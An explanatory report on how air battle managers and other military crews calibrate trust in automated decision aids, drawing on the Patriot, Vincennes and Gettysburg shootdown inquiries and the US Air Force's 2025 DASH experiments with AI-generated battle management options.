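# Human-AI teaming in air battle management: calibrating trust, tracking operators' mental state and deciding under attack

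## Air battle management and what it means to trust a decision aid correctly

Air battle management means directing military aircraft and other weapons during an air battle. It involves tracking what is in the air, telling friendly forces about it, and deciding which of them should deal with which threat. In the US Air Force, the officers who do this are called air battle managers. Some work aboard the E-3 AWACS, a radar aircraft, and others work on the ground in a control and reporting center, which manages the radars and airspace of one sector. *Air Battle Managers*, Paulson's Air Force profile of the job, lists its core functions as orienting shooters, pairing shooters, solving problems, speeding decisions, bringing order and passing assessments up the chain of command. One officer in the profile compares the role to that of a football team's offensive coordinator, who watches from behind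 the scenes and changes the plan during play.

In experiments in 2025 and 2026, the Air Force tested software that proposes some of these decisions. Such software is a decision aid, meaning that it classifies, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. How much it helps depends partly on the operator, who has to follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, often with very little time to tell which. This is harder when an enemy tampers with the aid or the data it uses.

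### One engagement, from detection to monitoring

In an invented example of the job, an AWACS crew is protecting a tanker, an aircraft that refuels fighters in flight, and two pairs of fighters are on patrol nearby. A new radar contact appears 300 kilometres from the tanker and flies towards it at 900 kilometres an hour, so it will reach the tanker in 20 minutes. The air battle manager has less time than that to decide what to do, because the fighters need to meet the contact before it comes within missile range.

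Somebody first has to detect the contact, which means noticing it among dozens of others and judging that it is a real aircraft and worth attention. The crew then has to identify it. *Counterair Operations* (2019), the U.S. Air Force's doctrine for winning control of the air, calls this combat identification and separates three levels: whether the contact is friend, foe or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and what it intends to do. Electronic methods, such as a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, are normally the quickest. A missing answer is only weak evidence that the contact is not friendly, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken. The manager can then check whether the contact is following a route that the airspace plan reserves for friendly traffic, or ask a fighter pilot to go and look.

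Suppose the manager concludes that the contact is hostile and must now choose a weapon. One pair of fighters is closer but short of fuel. Another has plenty of fuel, but sending it would leave a gap in the patrol. A missile battery on the ground could reach the contact in eight minutes if the contact holds its course. The manager picks one and assigns it by voice or data link, with or without permission to fire. Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot, limit what the manager can authorise alone. According to the doctrine, when identification is difficult, the control and reporting center may be the lowest tactical level with authority to engage, so a crew in the air may have to ask for permission first.

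The crew then monitors the contact, which may turn away, split into two, or answer the radio query late. The manager has to be ready to call the fighters off, move the tanker and report to headquarters while the rest of the picture keeps changing. Gordon, Coovert and colleagues (2001) combined three earlier analyses of weapons directors, the AWACS crew members who control the fighters, and derived a list of 230 tasks.

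### Where a decision aid enters

DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes an Air Force model, developed in 2022, that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. "Perceive actionable entity" means deciding whether an object should become a target. "Match effectors" means choosing the best available weapon. "Generate battle courses of action" comes next and means proposing plans that state who does what, with which means and when. The Air Force hopes to have a separate small program for each decision.

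In the invented engagement, an aid might flag the contact, label it hostile, rank the fighters or write the whole plan. The stage at which it enters matters a good deal because each decision feeds the next, so an early error affects every later step. If an airliner is wrongly labelled hostile, for example, an excellent plan for shooting it down is more dangerous than a poor one.

Decision aids are attractive because they save time. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in one of the 2025 experiments, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while the software took less than one. Those plans were more elaborate than a single interception, but for a sense of scale, the invented contact flies 285 kilometres in 19 minutes and 15 kilometres in one.

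People who receive a plan in seconds do not learn the reasons behind it, as they would if they spent 19 minutes building it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing about US Army ground command, adopt the principle that pressing a button on a computer's indication, without understanding the situation, is not an acceptable level of human control. Errors can also look plausible on the screen. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general who gave the example of a bad match in which a weapon with an infrared sensor was proposed without regard to cloudy weather. An operator who knows the weapon will catch that error, given a moment to think about it.

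### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary much later work uses, defines trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting an aid's output or action stand in for one's own judgement, as when a manager routinely sends whichever fighters top the aid's list. Compliance is narrower and means accepting one particular recommendation or prompt, such as sending the recommended pair on one occasion, whatever the manager thinks of the aid in general.

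Trust in an aid, the intention to rely on it and actual reliance do not always change together, yet people often measure one and report it as another. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, though other factors can intervene at each step. A manager may trust the aid but have no time to call it up, or may trust their own judgement more. An overloaded manager may accept one recommendation after another from an aid they somewhat doubt, because they have no capacity left to work out an alternative. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (2023), de Visser, Momen and colleagues describe a laboratory case in which people put moral questions to an AI agent, presented either as a humanlike robot or as a web program. They rated the agent as highly trustworthy but had little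 intention of relying on it. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical model from the Air Force Research Laboratory, likewise treats trust as only one of the attitudes that lead people to use a system or leave it alone. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that managers trust an aid, and a rise in reported trust is weak evidence that they will use it.

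Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the aid's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Over-reliance is following the aid when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the aid when following it would have done better. Both definitions compare the aid with the alternative, so an operator who would be right half the time should follow an aid that is right 70% of the time, but one who would be right 90% of the time should ignore it.

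### Knowing which recommendation is wrong

An operator can know how often an aid is right and still use it badly. For example, suppose an aid labels 100 contacts as hostile or not and gets 90 right. An operator who knows this accepts 90 of the labels and reverses 10, so the acceptance rate matches the aid's accuracy. If the operator reverses the 10 wrong labels, all 100 contacts end up correctly labelled. If the operator picks the 10 at random, about 82 are correct, and if the operator reverses 10 labels that were right, 80 are. Accepting every label would have given 90, so an operator who overrules the aid without knowing where it fails does worse than one who never overrules it.

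Lee and See define three further properties of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is trust that attaches to a particular function or mode instead of the whole system, so that a manager might trust the aid's fuel calculations and doubt its identifications. Temporal specificity is trust that follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An attack makes this last property hard to maintain, because an aid with a good record over six months may have become unreliable that morning.

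Operators find specific trust difficult even without an enemy. De Visser and colleagues describe a simulation in which participants supervised four drones with automatic target recognition and could open an image to verify each identification. In one condition, one drone's identifications were right 70% of the time and the other three drones' were always right. Participants who received information about performance checked the faulty drone more than the others. But they also checked the three perfect drones more often, and trusted them less, than participants whose four drones were all perfect. Feedback on each drone's performance together with scenario-based training gave the best checking rates and response times.

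Better calibration does not always improve results, either. The US National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter of their report on human-AI teaming, cites conflicting studies and concludes that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. Part of the explanation is that when the operator and the aid do well and badly on the same cases, it makes little difference which of them the operator believes. If the aid in the example fails only on contacts that would also have fooled the operator, nothing the operator knows can raise the result above 90. If the two fail on different contacts, the operator can improve the result by recognising which contacts each is likely to get wrong.

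### Three ways of measuring trust

de Visser and colleagues sort measures of trust into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Self-report means asking, usually with a rating scale after the task. It is the only direct route to an attitude, but the answer comes late, people may misremember or say what seems expected, and a question in the middle of an engagement interrupts it. Behavioural measures record what operators do: how often they accept a recommendation, how often they open the image to check, how long they look. These show reliance, and they show it as it happens, though workload, self-confidence or a standing order can produce the same behaviour as trust. Physiological measures use bodily signals such as heart rate, gaze or brain activity. They can run continuously without a question being put to anyone, at the price of a longer inference. In one experiment that de Visser and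 colleagues report, participants watched an algorithm perform a task while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the responses to the algorithm's answers differed between high and low reliability. That links a signal to reliability in a controlled task. It does not give a reading of trust for a person who is also tired, talking on two radios and worried about a tanker.

### When to follow an aid that may be compromised

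A small calculation shows how reliability and the risk of attack combine. An operator has to decide whether contacts are hostile, and alone is right 75% of the time. The aid is right 90% of the time when it is intact and 50% when an attacker has compromised it, which for a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. If q is the probability that the aid is compromised, an operator who follows it is right with probability

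0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.9 − 0.4q.

Following the aid is better when 0.9 − 0.4q exceeds 0.75, which means q must be below 0.375. These numbers are invented but plausible. DefenseScoop reports that about 70% of one vendor's recommendations in a 2025 experiment were viable, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%.

The operator should still follow the aid's recommendation when there is a one in three chance that an enemy has compromised the aid. Following an intact aid gains 15 percentage points and following a compromised one loses 25, so the aid is worth following until the probability of compromise reaches 15/(15 + 25), or 0.375. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that the attack doesn't affect the operator's own judgement.

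The assumption about the operator's judgement is doubtful in air battle management, because the operator and the software often work from the same radars and data links. If false tracks on the screen cut the operator's accuracy from 75% to 60% during an attack, the threshold rises to 0.6 even though the aid has not improved.

The operator should also update q over time, because each disagreement with the aid is evidence that it is compromised. If the operator and the aid make their errors independently, they disagree on 30% of contacts when the aid is intact and on 50% when it is compromised. An operator who starts with q at 0.25 should raise it to about 0.36 after one disagreement and to about 0.48 after a second in a row, which is past the threshold. Agreements lower the estimate. Operators can collect this evidence only if they form a judgement before looking at the recommendation, which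 takes time and attention. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* describes a common bias, all-or-none thinking, in which people believe that a machine should be abandoned once it has made an error. An intact aid in this example errs on one contact in ten, so a single mistake is a weak reason to abandon it.

The answer changes most when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that shooting at a friendly or civilian aircraft is four times as bad as missing a hostile one, and that half of 100 contacts are hostile. A cautious operator makes 25 errors, of which 5 are wrong shots and 20 are misses. The intact aid makes 5 wrong shots and 5 misses.

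| Who decides | Wrong shots | Missed hostile aircraft | Cost | Follow the aid while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 5 | 20 | 40 | |
| Intact aid | 5 | 5 | 25 | |
| Compromised aid, random errors | 25 | 25 | 125 | 15% |
| Compromised aid, every contact labelled hostile | 50 | 0 | 200 | 9% |
| Compromised aid, every contact labelled friendly | 0 | 50 | 50 | 60% |

All three compromised aids are right half the time, yet the threshold ranges from 9% to 60%, so the attacker's goal matters as much as the drop in accuracy. The bottom two rows are the extremes, because a real attacker would avoid anything as conspicuous as labelling every contact the same way.

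The operator can also do better than following or ignoring the aid, for example by firing only when both judge the contact hostile. If their errors are independent and a compromised aid errs at random, the expected penalty under this rule is 25 + 20q, compared with 25 + 100q for following the aid. The rule is never worse than following the aid, and it beats the operator alone until q reaches 0.75. However, it misses more targets. Even when the aid is intact, 23 of the 50 hostile aircraft get through, compared with 5 if the operator follows the aid. A ship's crew with missiles inbound might well consider a missed target worse than a mistaken shot, and the rule would then look reckless.

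The arithmetic leaves out the operator's other tasks and the possible effects of suspicion. The National Academies point out that relying on an aid that performs worse than the person would can make sense if it frees attention for something more important. They also suggest, as a working hypothesis, that actively suspecting a teammate is a different mode of thinking from looking for reasons to trust it, and that people may switch between the two. If so, an operator who hears that the system may have been hacked will not necessarily adjust q by a sensible amount.

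### How far evidence from other crews carries over

Much of the evidence on trust in decision aids comes from pilots, drone crews and ships' officers, and only a small minority of the people tested were air battle managers.

Officers in a warship's combat information center have the task closest to an air battle manager's. They watch unknown tracks, try to identify them and decide whether to fire, under rules of engagement and with minutes or less to spare. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe a prototype aid for these officers in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*. But the officers are defending their own ship, mostly with its own weapons. An air battle manager usually directs other people's aircraft across a much larger area and has more ways to delay a shot, such as sending a pilot to look.

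Drone crews, like air battle managers, supervise several things at once on a screen, far from the objects it shows. But the tasks in drone studies tend to be easier to check. Participants in the four-drone simulation could open the image and see for themselves, whereas an air battle manager who doubts an identification may have no image to check. Pilots have real experience of automation and danger, but they can feel an autopilot do something odd within seconds, while an air battle manager may not notice a poor pairing of fighters and targets for ten minutes.

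Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Experiments on students may therefore understate how readily trained crews accept a machine's recommendations. Most trust experiments also put one person in front of one aid, while an AWACS crew works as a team, with several weapons directors under a senior director. A colleague's visible doubt or a story about last week's exercise can change how a crew treats a tool, and researchers can't observe that influence in an experiment with a single participant.

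## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown of 1988

Much of the evidence on how crews decide when lives are at stake comes from official inquiries into shootdowns, since people in simulator studies know that nobody will die if they choose badly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews shot down two friendly aircraft with Patriot, a ground-based missile system whose computers track and classify objects in the air. In 1988, the crew of a US Navy cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. Neither case is as clear an example of poorly calibrated trust as it first seems. Analysts have used Patriot as an example of operators who trusted a machine too much, while the *Vincennes* looks like the reverse because the ship's computers held correct data and the crew got it wrong.

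None of the people who fired was an air battle manager, and some of them believed that they were under attack themselves.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, reconstructs what happened to the second. As its pilot began to descend, a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles tracked the aircraft. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions and therefore threatens the battery itself. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired,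 and their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard.

The computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the automatic radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

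The aircraft could have identified itself in either of two IFF modes, and both failed. The battery was sending queries in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not indicate. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's equipment altogether. Procedures existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow them only if they knew that it was broken.

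The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew, not the computer, launched the missile.

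The computer nevertheless performed most of the tasks before that point. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to choose the icon, so an operator who noticed both might have mistaken them for two independent signs of a missile.

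The second shootdown killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a tactical ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not cover what that crew saw or how long they had, and its full report is classified. The argument about how far Patriot crews trusted their system therefore rests mostly on the Tornado shootdown.

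### Did the Patriot crews rely on the system too much?

The best-known argument that over-reliance caused the Patriot shootdowns is in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley attributes them to automation bias, meaning over-reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and follow its recommendations without thinking. He traces the bias through the system's history. Designers automated functions without working out what was left for the operators to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not cover it. Success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Training consisted largely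 of rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained the officers who control Patriot engagements to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

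Hawley's study is not a strong test of whether operators trusted the automation too much. The general who requested it had already complained of their "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley notes that his findings match the general's concerns. His team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre, and observed training there in 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

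The Royal Air Force board agreed about the training. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they had practised on generic threats instead of on spotting false alarms. However, it listed training as one of several factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications, the IFF failures and planners' routing of aircraft past the batteries. It found that the crew had followed the self-defence rules, but that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

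The board was more confident about some factors than others. A Mode 4 reply *would* have prevented the engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would *probably* have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A better picture of the airspace would have made the crew *more likely* to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The board was therefore surest about a factor involving equipment on the Tornado, which more doubt among the battery's crew would not have repaired.

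Sources also disagree about whether the crew had time to question the classification. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military systems, argue that operators in both shootdowns had the ability and the time to examine the tracks, and could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptor in flight. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, an article on an Australian Army forum, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification to its destruction. This is compatible with the board's one minute because the three minutes include the time until the missile hit. The length of the interval matters less than the crew's options, which were to watch the track a little longer or call the neighbouring battery. Both meant waiting, which might have killed them if the missile had been real.

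By Hawley's count, US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The computer had reported a ballistic missile in ten of them, correctly in nine, and an anti-radiation missile in the other, incorrectly. A crew whose trust was specific to each function, in Lee and See's sense, would have believed a ballistic missile label much more readily than an anti-radiation missile label. These numbers are very small, and they leave out any false labels on which crews held their fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known them, since it fired in the first days of the war.

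A low error rate per aircraft does not help a crew much when almost every aircraft is friendly. The Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of its 11 engagements. Peacetime tests could easily have missed an error this rare. Razin and Alexander write that testing before the war included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories, and that many wartime sorties had features that were absent from those tests.

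The Tornado engagement counts as over-reliance under the definition used for air battle managers, because waiting would probably have been better than following the system's label. But this does little to show that the crew's trust was unreasonable. Nobody had told them that the system confused aircraft with missiles, the query that should have cleared the Tornado went unanswered, and they could not see the wider air picture. The people who had access to the test results and still taught crews not to question the system clearly trusted it more than the evidence justified.

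What an air force should change depends on which reading is right. If the crews were biased, teaching them to question the computer might have saved the Tornado. If they had nothing to check it against, the same teaching would have made them delay, which was the right response that night but would be the wrong one under a real attack. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with better IFF and better shared information. The first recommendation depends heavily on the other two.

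### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and controls the ship's missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire two missiles, which destroyed the aircraft nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

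The ship's computers had recorded incoming signals on magnetic tape. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* summarises the recordings, which show that the airliner climbed steadily, held a roughly constant heading and continuously transmitted an IFF code in Mode III, which civil air traffic control uses. Data and testimony from another American warship, the USS *Sides*, agree with this. The crew had estimated the airliner's speed at 450 knots, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, it was flying far slower.

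Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a team of five officers investigated the Vincennes shootdown for the Navy. He submitted the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) on 28 July, less than four weeks after the shootdown, and the Secretary of Defense approved its findings in August. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, and that these errors led Rogers to judge it a threat. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Rogers was therefore looking for proof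 that the aircraft was harmless, and a report that it was descending suggested that it was a threat.

The inquiry's published conclusions describe crew members who misread the Aegis data instead of rejecting it. They would have done better to go by what Aegis recorded, but that does not establish under-reliance, because people can misread an instrument they trust completely.

The Navy's leaders emphasised stress as the explanation. The crew were in a gun battle and had very little time, and people make mistakes under that kind of pressure. But stress alone does not explain why they made this particular mistake. An expectation of attack might, because someone who expects a fighter to dive at the ship may read unclear numbers as a dive.

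The display may have made that easier. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci's announcement that the Navy would give Aegis operators psychological tests and modify the devices that show critical information about approaching targets. Since the Navy planned to change the equipment too, the Pentagon evidently did not regard the matter as purely human error. The tapes prove that Aegis recorded a climb, but not that the climb was easy to see. If a screen gives altitude only as a number, for example, an operator has to remember the last number to know whether the aircraft is going up or down.

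A study in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, catalogued as *The Vicennes incident*, uses Fogarty's unclassified data to examine another possibility, that the track numbers Aegis gave flight 655 and another aircraft in the area were transposed. An operator who asked for the altitude of the wrong number would then have received the other aircraft's altitude instead of flight 655's.

Whether more trust in Aegis would have helped depends on which of these things happened.

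| What may have happened | What the operator had on the screen | Would more trust in Aegis have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the climb and discounted it | The airliner's correct altitude | Yes |
| The operator misread the numbers | The airliner's correct altitude, perhaps in a form that was hard to read | Only if it led the operator to look again |
| The operator called up the wrong track | Another aircraft's altitude | No, because the operator already believed the screen |

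Under-reliance describes only the top row, which has the least support in the published findings. The Navy also had an interest in the answer. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that senior officers had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, which was already controversial. That interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that the system "functioned well", since the system had to present information clearly as well as record it accurately. It is no reason to doubt the tapes, which the data from the Sides support.

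### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. The full investigation report, which several outlets quote at length, contains much more about how the crew used their equipment.

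The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the crew believed they were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew supplied that label themselves, whereas the Patriot crew had accepted a machine's label for the Tornado.

They did so partly because they thought that other systems would have shown if the jets were friendly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on frequent, intermittent IFF failures, including out-of-date IFF information on the screens. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. Yet the people on watch had what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that both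 systems were working properly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

An invented example shows how much such a belief can matter. Suppose that ten of every eleven unidentified contacts are friendly, that a friendly aircraft answers an IFF query 95% of the time if the ship's equipment works and never if it is broken, and that a hostile missile never answers.

| Chance that the IFF equipment is broken | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
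|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 100% | 9% |

A crew certain that the IFF works should think a silent contact is probably hostile, but if they allow even a one in ten chance that it is broken, they should think the contact is probably friendly. The Gettysburg's crew reasoned as if the top row applied, when their equipment was much nearer the bottom row. This is a clearer case of over-reliance than the Tornado shootdown, because the crew had reason to suspect the equipment. It had been failing for weeks, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have indicated that the jets were friendly.

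The investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship) and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged the decision to fire wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. That standard is demanding because it includes information that somebody could have brought to his attention but nobody did.

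The investigators, as quoted by The War Zone, listed the deficient condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the same article's account of an IFF malfunction. One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

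### What an inquiry can establish about trust

Nobody asked these crews before they fired how much they trusted their systems. Investigators can recover what a computer recorded, which codes a battery had loaded and what the rules of engagement allowed. Firing is evidence that a crew relied on its system, but investigators have to infer how much the crew trusted it.

Several attitudes could have led to the launch in Kuwait. The crew might have believed the missile symbol completely, doubted it but fired because doctrine called for engaging early, or thought it was probably wrong but fired because they feared being hit more than making a mistake. Only in the first case would they have trusted the machine too much, but the record would be the same in all three.

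Interviews can help to separate these, but witnesses speak after learning what they hit, and sometimes with their careers at stake. The "false belief" on the Gettysburg is the closest these inquiries come to a finding about a crew's attitude to a system, but it concerns whether the equipment was switched on and working, a simpler matter than how far the crew would have believed it over their own judgement.

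Another problem with using automation bias to explain accidents is that inquiries start from the accidents. The Army taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, and crews with that training also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. No inquiry examined whether they had trusted the computer too much in those engagements. If the crews who succeeded and the crews who failed trusted the system equally, that trust may have been necessary for the shootdowns of friendly aircraft, but something else must explain the difference. In the Tornado shootdown, it was the lack of an IFF response and a set of criteria that an aircraft coming in to land could meet.

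Inquiries have better evidence about the trust that an organisation teaches, because the teaching leaves documents and training schedules behind. The Royal Air Force board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system. On other points, the investigators were often more cautious than the people who later cited them. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of failure, and Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the Tornado findings to Parliament, said that there was no single cause.

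To show that automation bias caused the Tornado shootdown, researchers would need to give comparable crews the same one-minute scenario, showing some the missile symbol and others only the speed, height and heading of an unlabelled track. The symbol would be the cause if crews without it held their fire much more often, but if they fired just as often, the problem would be mostly the information the crew had.

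## The US Air Force's experiments with AI-generated options, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Crews worked through a simulated air battle on their own and then a similar one with AI tools. The crews included serving air battle managers doing their own kind of work, so the results apply to the job far more directly than those of studies of students or pilots. By September 2026 the Air Force had reported on five events. Its published figures mostly cover how quickly the software produced options and how many of those options would have worked. They include very little about how well the crews could tell good options from bad ones.

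### How the experiments work

The experiments take place in Las Vegas under the 805th Combat Training Squadron, which runs the Air Force's test centre for tactical command and control. The site is unclassified, so software companies can bring new code there without waiting months for permission to connect it to a secret network. The Advanced Battle Management System Cross-Functional Team, an Air Force office that develops new methods of command and control, leads the experiments. Researchers from the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, study the operators.

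Each of the three events in 2025 covered one of the 52 decisions in the Air Force's model of command and control. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, air battle managers first run a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations to set a baseline, while software developers watch to learn where the crews need help. Over about two weeks, the developers write their tools and test them in repeated simulations, while air battle managers sit beside them and point out problems. At the end, the crews run another scenario with the new tools, and analysts compare the results with the baseline.

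A weakness of this design is that the unaided run always comes first. By the final run, the crews have had up to two weeks of extra practice, much of it spent explaining the task to programmers. That practice may explain part of any improvement in the crews' own decisions, though it can't explain how the software produces options in seconds. The published accounts don't mention either of the usual controls for practice, which are to give half the crews the tool first or to repeat the unaided run at the end.

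The organisers, though, wanted to find out what the Air Force should ask for when it buys such software, rather than run a laboratory study. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron in 2025, told DefenseScoop that the aim was to prove "that the process was better", not that one vendor had beaten another.

### DASH 1: what to do about an object

The April 2025 event covered "perceive actionable entity". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains this as working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable once something has appeared on the screen. The action may be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. Four company teams and a team of the squadron's own programmers built tools for American and Canadian air battle managers. They could present the recommendations however they liked,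 as long as the tools stayed within limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available.

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the cross-functional team, said that crews with the tools took one-seventh as long to decide, on average. He said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

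Only the seven-fold time saving describes people and software working together. The other figures compare the software with people. If "on par" means that the same share of answers was wrong, three times as many valid solutions also means three times as many invalid ones. For example, if a crew working alone produced 20 valid solutions and 5 invalid ones, the software would produce 60 valid and 15 invalid, and someone would have to identify the invalid ones.

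Henley also mentions anecdotal evidence that the tools made battle managers more confident in their decisions. That would be an improvement if their decisions also became more accurate, but the Air Force did not publish an error rate for crews using the tools.

### DASH 2: which weapon to use

In July 2025 six company teams and one military team built tools for "match effectors", the task of choosing a weapon. The scenario was an air attack into enemy territory. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the choice is slow because a battle manager may have to find several things at once for a single target: a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. The simulation also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force crews rarely direct.

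When an order to deal with a target arrived, the tool copied it and displayed a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

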